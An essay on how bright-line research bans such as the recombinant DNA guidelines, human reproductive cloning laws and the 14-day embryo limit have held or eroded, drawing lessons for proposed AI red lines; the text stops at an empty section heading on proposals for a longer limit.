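# How bright-line prohibitions on research hold or erode, and what this implies for AI red lines

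## What a bright-line research ban is and how one can erode

A bright-line research ban is a rule that uses a simple test to forbid a whole class of experiments, without weighing harms and benefits case by case. Biology has several. Many countries forbid creating a cloned baby or starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and many that allow embryo research forbid growing an embryo for more than 14 days. The US government has at times refused to fund experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. Some of these rules have existed for decades, long enough to see which ones held and how others eroded.

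Proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) now use bright lines too. In September 2025 a coalition of organisations, scientists and former heads of state asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the campaign. A red line for AI is a bright-line prohibition on a capability (what a system can do), a behaviour (what it does) or a use (what people do with it).

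### Lines and standards

A bright line is both simple and settled in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) uses timing to explain the distinction lawyers draw between rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges a particular act. "Grow no embryo past day 14" is a rule, while "Grow an embryo only as long as the science justifies" is a standard, and nobody knows exactly what the standard forbids until someone rules on a case. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate matter. A tax code, for example, settles most things in advance but still runs to thousands of pages.

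The usual argument for a line is that it is easy to check. Anyone with access to the laboratory's records can see whether an embryo was grown past 14 days. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule published beforehand than a standard that gets its content later. A line is also hard to argue around. John Roberts, then a lawyer in private practice and later Chief Justice, told the Supreme Court that balancing tests are "vague, indeterminate, manipulable" and that the result depends on who does the balancing. As the legal scholar Joseph Blocher recounts, Roberts was arguing for a client, though the Court did reject the balancing test in that case. The same worry applies to research, because the people best able to judge an experiment are often the people who want to run it.

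A bright-line rule forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones, because the feature that is easy to check (days, litres, the source of the money) only roughly tracks the danger. A standard can follow the danger more closely and take account of later knowledge. This matters in a young field, where rule-makers have to guess which experiments will turn out to be risky.

### Whom a ban binds

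Whom a ban binds and who can change it depend mostly on its legal form. A criminal statute, such as Britain's ban on reproductive cloning, applies to everyone inside the country's borders, whoever funds the work, and only the legislature can change it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and binds individual scientists only through the laws those states pass. An example from biology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on March 26, 1975. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) discuss it alongside a meeting held a month earlier at Asilomar in California, where individual scientists rather than governments drew up the limits.

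A funding condition withholds public money from an activity without making the activity illegal, so a laboratory with private backers can ignore it. A professional guideline is weaker still, because it relies on colleagues' disapproval and whatever employers and journals choose to enforce. A company promise binds only the company that made it, and that company can usually rewrite it. The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 technology organisations signed after a 2024 summit in Seoul, are promises of this kind.

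### How a ban loses its force

A ban may be permanent on its face, or it may be a moratorium, meaning a temporary halt with or without a stated end date or stated conditions for lifting it. Either kind can erode. Erosion is the loss of a ban's practical force without an open decision to repeal it, and it happens by at least six routes:

- Breach: in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although Chinese rules forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.
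- Narrowed definition: in 1999 US government lawyers concluded that stem cells taken from embryos were not themselves embryos, so a ban on federal money for embryo research did not cover work on them.
- Carve-out, an exception that leaves the general ban standing: in 2015 Britain let clinics use a donor's mitochondria to prevent inherited disease, and kept its ban on other heritable changes.
- Relocation to another country or funder: a Wisconsin team isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998 with company money, because Congress had barred federal funds for research that destroys embryos.
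- Lapse: a clause in yearly US spending laws stops the drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos, and the block ends in any year when Congress leaves the clause out.
- Weaker wording: in December 1981 a US advisory committee published draft rules on genetic engineering that replaced prohibitions with "admonishments", as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records.

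The same event can look like erosion to one observer and sensible reform to another, so it helps to distinguish erosion from two other ways of ending a ban. Open repeal happens when the body that owns the rule announces that it is withdrawing it and gives its reasons. Planned lifting happens when a ban includes from the start a condition for loosening or ending it (a relaxation condition) and someone later finds that the condition holds. Either can be a mistake, but the public can see it happen and argue with the reasons, which is much harder when a legal memo narrows a definition. A carve-out can also come from open and careful debate, as Britain's did, so listing carve-outs as a way a ban can weaken doesn't settle whether a given exception was wrong.

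### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

The first big test of these distinctions came from recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together DNA from different organisms. By 1973 molecular biologists could put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some feared that an escaped microbe might spread drug resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes.

In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reports that the letter asked researchers not to build new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other) that would bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to strains without them, and not to join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. Berg had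 already postponed an experiment of this kind himself. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The group also asked for a federal advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975. No law or penalty enforced the halt, but by Fredrickson's account scientists did stop, including Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who gave up experiments already under way.

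About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to discuss the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments. James Watson, who had helped to launch the halt, now wanted it lifted without the kind of categorical restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. On the last morning an overwhelming majority backed the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, who objected to endorsing a statement without seeing its wording.

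*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the halt with four levels of containment matched to estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and incinerated exhaust air. It still prohibited cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture that could make harmful products.

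The 1974 conditions had been met only loosely. Berg and colleagues admitted that evaluating the hazards had "proved to be extremely difficult", and the specially weakened bacteria they were counting on were still in development. The meeting did have a credible plan for containment and a promise to tighten or loosen it as evidence came in.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of the work, turned that plan into formal guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists six classes of deferred experiment, which now included releasing engineered organisms into the environment and making plant diseases more virulent. The committee could grant exceptions to the 10-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society. For everything else, the guidelines set containment high at the start, allowed changes only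 on substantial new information, and required a review at least yearly. The guidelines therefore combined a bright line with a graded system and included a condition for relaxing the rules.

The NIH guidelines were also a condition of funding. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a statute because they were easier to revise and scientists would obey them for fear of losing grants. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Accounts differ on whether private laboratories were forced to comply. The library's history says federal agencies compelled them to, while Johnson, writing for the Congressional Research Service in 1982, called industry's compliance voluntary. Johnson's account fits better with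 a failed 1980 Senate bill that would have required laboratories outside the guidelines to at least notify the government of their work.

NIH began loosening the guidelines in December 1978, when it eased containment for work with *E. coli* and set out a procedure for later changes. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting and debate it in public, and then the director would decide. In January 1980 NIH lowered containment again for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether, so the guidelines no longer covered most of the field.

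Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, a co-author of the Asilomar statement, wanted to go further. In April 1981 they proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee's December draft, the one with "admonishments", grew out of that proposal. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money and required prior review of certain experiments.

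### Planned lifting, and the case against it

By the definitions above, most of this is planned lifting. When Berg's group called for the halt, it also named the conditions for ending it. The 1976 guidelines included a test for revising them, and after 1978 NIH announced each proposed change before deciding on it. Evidence also supported loosening the rules. A scientific meeting at Falmouth in 1977 had concluded that the conversion of K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen was not a serious hazard, and the experiments had produced no harmful effects.

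In one change, NIH altered the condition for loosening its rules rather than only loosening them because the condition held, though it did so in a published document after a public hearing. While NIH was preparing the 1976 rules, the ethicist Daniel Callahan urged that the benefit of the doubt go to the "worriers" rather than the researchers, as recorded in an annotated *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The requirement of substantial new information before any loosening also favored caution. The 1978 revision suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now carry the burden of proof. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the affair, describes coordinated efforts by European molecular biologists and NIH to relax the American rules.

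Critics object more broadly. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controls fell because interested parties, including governments, corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists, used their influence, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had complained from the start that the agency paying for the research should not regulate it. At Asilomar, Science for the People circulated a letter asking that the halt continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy more in the approach to scientific self-regulation that it crystallised than in any specific rule.

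Wright's charge and the label "planned lifting" can both be right, because people with a stake in the outcome can still follow a planned procedure. But the critics do show how much depended on who decided whether the conditions had been met. A condition such as "better evaluated" has no numerical threshold, and the scientists who decided in 1975 that work could resume were mostly the ones waiting to resume it. The good safety record since then doesn't answer this objection, because nobody had that record in 1975. Fredrickson makes the same point about hindsight while defending the conference.

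The oversight committee lasted decades longer than the controversy. NIH replaced it in December 2019, and few people outside American science noticed, according to Hammond (2020) in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*.

### Five questions for every case

Later bans differ in subject and in legal form, but the same questions apply to each.

1. What exactly does the rule forbid? The 10-litre limit was easy to test. "Potentially harmful" products were not, and the vaguer term leaves more room for a narrowed definition.

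2. Whom does it bind? The answer shows where relocation is possible. In 1976 it was possible, at least on paper, for any company that took no federal money.

3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? NIH could revise its guidelines several times in four years because no legislature had to vote. That helped it to respond to evidence, and would have helped it just as much to respond to pressure.

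4. Who wants to cross the line, and how badly? A ban on something nobody wants will look like a success. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, and finds the motives hard to untangle: fear of the risk in some cases, cost or bureaucratic infighting in others. Maas also warns of the opposite mistake, in which observers assume that an abandoned technology was never viable and so overlook real restraint.

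5. How would anyone notice a crossing? Under the 1976 system NIH learned the details of experiments from the investigators themselves. From January 1980 many of those working with K-12 had to tell only a committee at their own institution.

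## Human reproductive cloning: a prohibition that has held

Reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the nuclear DNA of an existing person. *Pure Cloning* (Takala and Häyry, 2025) reports that more than thirty countries outlawed it within a few years of 1997, and that no reliable report of a cloned person has appeared since. The bans look successful on that record, but how much they contributed is less clear, because for much of the period probably nobody could have cloned a person even with permission.

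### How nuclear transfer works

The technique is somatic cell nuclear transfer, in which the DNA comes from a body ("somatic") cell rather than an egg or sperm. It has four steps.

1. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds almost all of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg.
2. The scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, into the emptied egg.
3. An electrical pulse or a chemical makes the egg start dividing, as fertilisation normally would.
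4. The embryo either goes into a uterus, in the hope of a birth, or stays in the laboratory, where scientists can try to extract stem cells from it.

The hard part of cloning is biochemical, because a skin cell has shut down many of the genes that an embryo needs, and the egg has to turn them back on before development can proceed. This reprogramming is inefficient, as *Technical Challenges in the Derivation of Human Pluripotent Cells* explains, and most attempts fail.

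Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used nuclear transfer to make Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team removed the genetic material from 277 eggs and fused the eggs with mammary gland cells. Only 29 began to grow as embryos, and one healthy lamb was born, on July 5, 1996.

The first three steps are the same whether the aim is a baby or stem cells. Lawmakers who wanted to prevent cloned babies could therefore ban the creation of any cloned embryo or only its transfer to a uterus, and they argued over that choice for the next decade.

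### The first bans

The Roslin team's result became public on February 24, 1997. Eight days later President Clinton barred all federal agencies from funding human cloning. He explained in the *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997) that the existing limits on embryo research did not bind every agency and did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation. He also asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily.

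In June, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997), a federal advisory body, judged in *Recommendations of the Commission* that it was "morally unacceptable" at that time for anyone, publicly funded or not, to try to create a child by nuclear transfer. The members agreed on this mainly because the technique was unsafe. They asked Congress for a legal ban that would expire after three to five years, with an expert review before then. For the moment, they considered it "an open question" whether the country should eventually permit cloning or ban it permanently.

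ETC Group, a campaign organisation then called RAFI, replied that "a five year ban is no ban at all". The objection has some force. An expiry date is weaker than a relaxation condition because the ban ends if legislators do nothing, even when the danger is unchanged. Congress could have learned of the danger from the commission's review and still not voted to extend the ban.

European governments took the opposite approach. On January 12, 1998, they opened for signature a protocol to the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine that also restricts heritable changes to the genome. The *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead, and defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear genes.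 It has no expiry date and allows no exceptions, although a state can withdraw with a few months' notice.

The reasons differed too. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) bases the ban on human dignity and on protecting people from having someone else choose their genetic make-up. Better laboratory technique would steadily weaken the American commission's argument but not this one.

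Nineteen countries signed the protocol at once, as Jeremy Laurance reported in *The Independent*, and it came into force in March 2001. Its drafters got agreement partly by taking no position on cloning cells for research and by letting each country define "human being". A state could therefore sign without settling the hardest question, which was whether a cloned embryo in a dish was a human being.

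### Britain's emergency Act

Britain did not sign, but its government believed it already had a ban. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use an embryo without a licence, and the licensing authority refused to license reproductive cloning. But the Act referred to "live human embryos where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. Government lawyers advised in 1997 that a court would go by the Act's purpose rather than its literal words.

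The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged that reading, and on November 15, 2001 the High Court agreed with the group. The health minister Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that anyone could now clone a human embryo, whether for research or to produce a child, without regulation under the Act (Hansard, 2001). One MP called it ironic that an anti-abortion group had brought this about.

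The government introduced a bill six days after the ruling. The Lords passed it in one day on November 26, the Commons did the same on November 29, and it became law on December 4, according to the Department of Health's official notes, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). Ministers were worried about an Italian fertility doctor who had long threatened to clone a baby, and on November 25 an American company had announced the first cloned human embryos. Hansard records that the MP Alan Beith thought the hurry absurd because nobody was likely to achieve a cloned pregnancy in the weeks that proper scrutiny would take.

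The only operative rule in the UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to put into a woman's body an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The word "cloning" appears only in the title. The minister Hazel Blears told the Commons that the drafters had deliberately named no technique, so that the ban would also cover methods that then seemed impossible (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*). The test is easy to apply because it depends only on how the embryo was made. Critics pointed out that the Act did not cover putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, or stop a laboratory from exporting cloned embryos.

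The emergency was brief. The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling on January 18, 2002 (Hansard, 2002), and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld that decision in March 2003. In 2008 the UK Parliament replaced the Act with a broader rule that only "permitted" embryos may be placed in a woman, and kept fertilisation as part of the definition.

This was a narrowed definition, one of the usual ways prohibitions erode, and Parliament closed the gap in 19 days. It could act that quickly because hardly anyone wanted to defend reproductive cloning and because the bill did not affect research cloning. Blears refused every request to widen the bill.

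### Agreement on babies, deadlock on embryos

Members of the US Congress also agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they never passed a law against it. They introduced the first bill within days of the Dolly news, and more in early 1998, after Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced a plan to clone a human being. One group of bills, mostly from Republicans, would have banned creating any cloned embryo. The other, mostly from Democrats, would have banned only transferring a cloned embryo to a uterus and left research legal.

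The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, whose authors oppose all human cloning, follows these bills through Congress. The House passed a total ban on July 31, 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either version. A bill to ban only reproductive cloning failed in the House in 2007, by 204 votes to 213.

Nearly everyone who voted no in that last vote wanted to stop cloned babies. They objected that a law allowing people to make cloned embryos but not to implant them would leave the embryos to be frozen forever or destroyed. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender said that it would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Supporters of a total ban also argued that if laboratories could make cloned embryos, someone would eventually bring one to birth.

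Opponents of the total ban saw it as an attack on medicine. The House bill also prohibited importing products derived from cloned embryos, so patients could have lost access to treatments developed abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), President Bush endorsed the Senate version in April 2002 and 40 Nobel laureates opposed it. Both sides preferred having no law to accepting the other's version.

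Bush's bioethics council split in much the same way. *Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams, 2006) reports that all the council's members opposed reproductive cloning, though they could not agree on exactly why, and that they divided 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. Two members who saw no ethical problem with research cloning had switched to supporting the moratorium to allow more time for discussion.

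That left a patchwork of federal and state rules. The Food and Drug Administration said in 1998 that cloning a child would need its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Some legal scholars questioned its authority, doubting that an embryo could count as a drug. By the mid-2010s, seventeen states had banned reproductive cloning, some of them along with research cloning, and more than half the states had no cloning law.

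The same argument took place on a larger scale at the United Nations, which set out in December 2001 to prepare a treaty against reproductive cloning. By 2003 it had two rival drafts. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002) lists both and their sponsors. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted to prohibit all human cloning. Fourteen countries, including Britain, China, Japan and Belgium, wanted a treaty aimed at reproductive cloning.

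Neither draft came to a vote. On November 6, 2003, Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The legal committee passed the motion 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly brought the subject back a year early, but by the end of 2004 it had given up on a treaty and was working on a non-binding declaration.

The committee approved the text in February 2005 by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on March 8 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that the text calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government could read that phrase as condemning all cloning, or only the kinds that are incompatible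 with dignity. Britain voted against the declaration even though it already had a criminal ban on reproductive cloning, and China, France, India, Japan and South Korea also voted against it. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning might well have attracted most governments on both sides, but many that voted for the declaration didn't want a treaty that implicitly tolerated other kinds of cloning.

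### What changed in the laboratory

Research cloning continued in countries that allowed it, but for years researchers announced more than they achieved. Advanced Cell Technology, the American company behind the 2001 news, had put nuclei from adult cells into 19 human eggs. Seven began to divide, and none got past about six cells. The company suspended the work in 2004 for lack of money.

By then South Korea seemed to have taken the lead. Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported stem cells from a cloned human embryo in February 2004, and eleven more lines (self-renewing cultures) matched to individual patients in May 2005. In November a co-author accused Hwang of misconduct over the source of the eggs, some of which had come from junior scientists in the laboratory. The university then investigated the data and found that the results in both papers were fabricated. Hwang lost the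 university post and all research grants, and in 2009 received a suspended two-year sentence for fraud and embezzlement (Greely 2019, *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*). The affair concerned research cloning, so it broke no ban on cloned babies, but it showed that one of the most celebrated groups in the field could not do what it claimed.

The real result came in 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon, a state with no cloning law, derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. The laboratory had paid women up to $5,000 for eggs. California's rules against such payments then kept the state's publicly funded laboratories from using the cells, so a funding condition still had some effect after the research had moved elsewhere. Other groups followed, including a South Korean team that used frozen eggs (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and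 Cord Blood Cells*).

In 2018 Chinese scientists produced two live macaques by nuclear transfer, the first primates cloned from body cells, after adding two substances that help the egg reprogram the new nucleus. *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* describes the method. The live-birth rate was 2.5%, which implies about 80 transferred embryos. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports five live monkeys from 325 cloned embryos put into 65 surrogate mothers, a rate of 1.5%.

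In 2025 Mitalipov's group reported a related technique for making human eggs from skin cells. Like cloning, it begins by putting a skin cell's nucleus into a donor egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The egg then has to discard half of the skin cell's chromosomes so that a sperm can supply the other half. Doctors had tried something similar in 2000 for a patient with no usable eggs. *Human artificial oocytes from patients' somatic cells* reports that the doctors reconstructed six eggs, fertilised three and froze the embryos at the two-cell stage. *In vitro gametogenesis* reports that the method has produced live young in mice, but from at most 3.7% of transferred embryos, and from none in some strains.

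A child born this way would have two genetic parents and would not be a copy of anyone, so the European protocol's ban on genetic identity would not apply. The key phrase in Britain's 2001 Act would not apply either, because fertilisation would have created the embryo. The 2008 replacement is stricter here because it requires the egg itself to be a permitted one. A prohibition can thus stay in place while researchers put the underlying technique to a related use that the drafters did not have in mind.

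### Did the ban prevent cloned babies?

In the late 1990s many people said that no ban could work. "Cloning is inevitable," Seed wrote in *Wired* magazine in 1998. "If I don't do it, someone else will." The same issue carried a fictional memoir of a clone born in 1999. A *Wired* cover story of February 2001 predicted a human clone within twelve months and quoted the president of a cloning company calling the procedure "too bloody easy". The company closed after losing a patent dispute in 2003. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, collected these predictions in a 2024 essay and argued that calling cloning inevitable had let people avoid asking whether it was desirable. He sees the same pattern in current claims about artificial general intelligence.

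The predictions failed, but that doesn't show that the bans were the reason, and it isn't certain that everyone complied. Severino Antinori, the director of a fertility clinic in Rome, claimed three cloned pregnancies in 2002. Panos Zavos, a former partner of Antinori, said in January 2004 that a cloned embryo was in a woman's uterus and two weeks later that the pregnancy had failed. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and later claimed thirteen. It never released a genetic test, saying that the parents feared losing custody. A DNA comparison between parent and child would settle any such claim, but outsiders cannot test a family they cannot identify. If even Zavos's account is true, someone attempted reproductive cloning despite the prohibition, and the attempt failed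 for biological reasons.

The high failure rate of cloning is the strongest rival explanation. In the 2019 monkey experiment, each live birth took 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers. Advanced Cell Technology had worked with about six eggs from each woman, so 65 human embryos would need at least eleven egg donors even if every egg produced an embryo. None of the company's eggs came close to doing so. Before 2013, nobody had shown that a cloned human embryo could develop far enough to yield stem cells, let alone a child. Technical difficulty alone could therefore explain the absence of human clones in the first sixteen years after Dolly.

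The American record also suggests that criminal law was not the main reason the prohibition held. If it had been, the most likely place for a cloned baby would have been a state without a cloning law. There were more than 25 such states, and no cloned baby appeared in any of them. But American researchers still faced the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over cloning, which had some practical effect. In April 2001 the agency investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, which closed soon afterwards.

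Karpf offers a better account of how restraint could work without a statute. A university team that set out to clone a child would have to deceive its ethics board and falsify its annual reports. Everyone involved would risk dismissal, and the junior scientists would become unemployable, for an experiment that would very probably fail. Without public money, the team would also need private backers, who rarely pay for research this uncertain. If Karpf is right, the funding ban and ordinary professional discipline mattered more than the threat of prison. The argument seems sound for universities but applies less to a private clinic with a rich client, which is where Antinori and Zavos were working.

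Low demand is a plausible explanation for why the prohibition has held, but there is little direct evidence for it. The 2001 *Wired* story featured a wealthy father hoping to replace a dead son, but it also described suppliers as preparing for "a market that doesn't quite exist yet". Most infertile couples had other options, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would mainly appeal to people who could produce no eggs or sperm but insisted on a genetic link. If the skin-cell technique ever becomes safe, it would serve many of those people better, because the child could be related to both partners.

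These explanations also overlap. Cloning stays dangerous partly because nobody may run the human trials that would improve it, and the danger puts off customers and investors. The ban therefore probably helped keep cloning unattractive, and it faced no serious challenge because cloning was difficult. The ban has deserved somewhat more credit since the monkey births of 2018, because a determined group could now at least attempt a human pregnancy with a method that has worked in another primate. A real test of the ban would require a technique about as reliable as IVF and a clinic with paying customers.

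### The case for permitting it

The philosophers Takala and Häyry think such a test is coming. They argue that cloning will sooner or later be safe enough to try, and that the usual debate confuses copying a person's genes with improving them. Fears of designer children concern improvement, so "pure" cloning, their term for copying without changes, would have to be judged separately.

Several objections still apply to it, including that it is unnatural, that it amounts to playing God and that a copied child would lose privacy and uniqueness. Takala and Häyry credit the philosopher Ruth Chadwick with listing and rejecting these as early as 1982. They also point out that indignation over the first IVF birth, in 1978, has long since faded, and suggest that opinion on cloning could shift as easily. Some legal scholars in the United States add that the constitutional right to make reproductive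 decisions might cover cloning. Takala and Häyry are not simply advocates of cloning, since they also question whether creating more human lives is good, which most people on both sides assume.

An obvious objection to the worry about uniqueness is that identical twins share their nuclear genes and do not seem to suffer for it. The Council of Europe anticipated this objection and exempted natural twins, on the grounds that their genes come from chance and that the wrong in cloning is one person choosing another's genes. Anyone who accepts that distinction has a reason to keep the ban however safe cloning becomes, while those who reject it must rely mostly on safety concerns and speculative psychological harms.

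Much of the public agreement on the ban has so far rested on safety, and people who support it for that reason may change their minds. Takala and Häyry expect utilitarian bioethicists, who accept the ban while cloning is clearly unsafe, to drop their support once the risk falls below some threshold. In 2002 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed an enforceable ban, but Congress never enacted it. The ban would have been reconsidered after five years only if there were compelling new data on safety and a national debate had shown that a review was warranted.

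By that standard the data are still poor. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a 2024 paper on monkey cloning, puts the usual live-birth rate for most cloned mammals at 1% to 3% and notes that one recently reported cloned rhesus monkey lived for less than twelve hours. Takala and Häyry, however, cite a 2020 study of cloned macaques with no sign of abnormal development as grounds for optimism.

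## The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit forbids scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks. For its first 25 years nobody could have broken it, as with the ban on cloned babies. In 2016 two laboratories grew embryos almost to day 14, and several expert bodies have since recommended a longer limit. As of December 2026, British law still sets the limit at 14 days.

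### What happens at day 14

A fertilised egg divides as it drifts towards the uterus, and by the end of the first week it is a hollow ball of cells. The outer layer will form much of the placenta, and a cluster inside will form the body and some supporting tissue. Around day six or seven the embryo begins to burrow into the lining of the uterus.

At about day 14, a groove called the primitive streak appears in the layer of cells that will become the body. It gives the embryo its symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, when that one layer becomes three, each of which forms different organs. Errors in this phase may cause some birth defects, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. An embryo can still split into identical twins until around the time the streak appears, so many ethicists treat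 the streak as the sign of individuation, meaning that there is now one definite individual.

### Why 14, and what the law forbids

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby, the British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its 1984 report, usually called the Warnock report, the committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" and avoided the question of when human life or personhood begins. It concluded that embryos deserved some legal protection, but not so much that all research on them had to stop. An American advisory board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979.

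The committee had two biological reasons for stopping at 14 days: the embryo cannot yet feel pain, and individuation has not happened. It wanted a limit that would let some research go ahead in a country deeply divided over it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out in a companion briefing on ethics that the committee did not claim an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

The Warnock committee also wanted a limit that people could check. Deciding whether the primitive streak has appeared takes an expert with a microscope, but as Warnock put it, "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes the remark and adds that Warnock freely admitted the number was arbitrary.

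The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibits keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The law presumes that the streak has appeared by the end of 14 days from the start of the embryo's creation, not counting time in a freezer. The prohibition therefore applies after 14 days even if the embryo develops slowly, and earlier if the streak appears sooner.

Growing an embryo past the 14-day limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison. To get a licence from the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), researchers must show that each experiment has a clear end point and that an auditor could confirm from the records when it stopped. The work must also serve at least one of eight purposes, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Parliament amended the list of purposes in 2001 but did not change the 14-day limit.

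Most countries that allow embryo research adopted the 14-day limit, though not always as law. Science Focus lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among those that follow it. The Dutch limit is in a statute, but the United States has no federal law setting one, so scientists there have mostly relied on professional guidelines. A privately funded American scientist who grew an embryo to day 15 might have trouble publishing the result, but would not have committed a federal crime.

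### From hypothetical to reachable

When the committee chose the 14-day limit, laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only five or six days. For more than 25 years there was "no scientific prospect" of going past the limit, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote in 2017, so scientists gave up nothing by obeying it.

Growing embryos into the second week was difficult because an embryo would normally have implanted in the uterus by then, and laboratories had no good substitute. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York published ways of growing embryos attached to a dish, where they went on organising themselves without any tissue from a mother. Accounts differ on how long the embryos grew. The Nuffield ethics briefing gives 14 days and its scientific companion gives 12 to 13, while PET, a British charity concerned with fertility and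 genetics, reported 13 at the time. The embryos did not develop entirely normally. Both teams ended their experiments within the limit, although no federal law required the New York team to do so.

That restraint is some evidence that the limit itself held researchers back, but perhaps not much, since nobody knows how long the embryos would have survived. Reviews commissioned by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics also found no published study that had grown a human embryo past day 14, even from countries where it might be legal. As with cloning in American states that had no cloning law, the published record cannot show whether this is due to technical difficulty, professional norms or fear of the public reaction. The council thinks that growing human embryos past day 14 has probably been possible for almost ten years. Other laboratories have grown monkey embryos to about day 27, though not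 reliably.

A limit is easy to keep while nobody can reach it, which is also a problem for AI companies' promises about capability thresholds that no model has yet reached. Calls to change the 14-day limit began within months of the 2016 papers. The council held a workshop on the question the next year and decided there were not yet strong grounds to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. Some critics of an extension still make this argument. Blackshaw and Rodger, for example, argued in 2021 that research on days 7 to 14 had only just become possible and that scientists should see what it produced first.

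### The proposals for a longer limit

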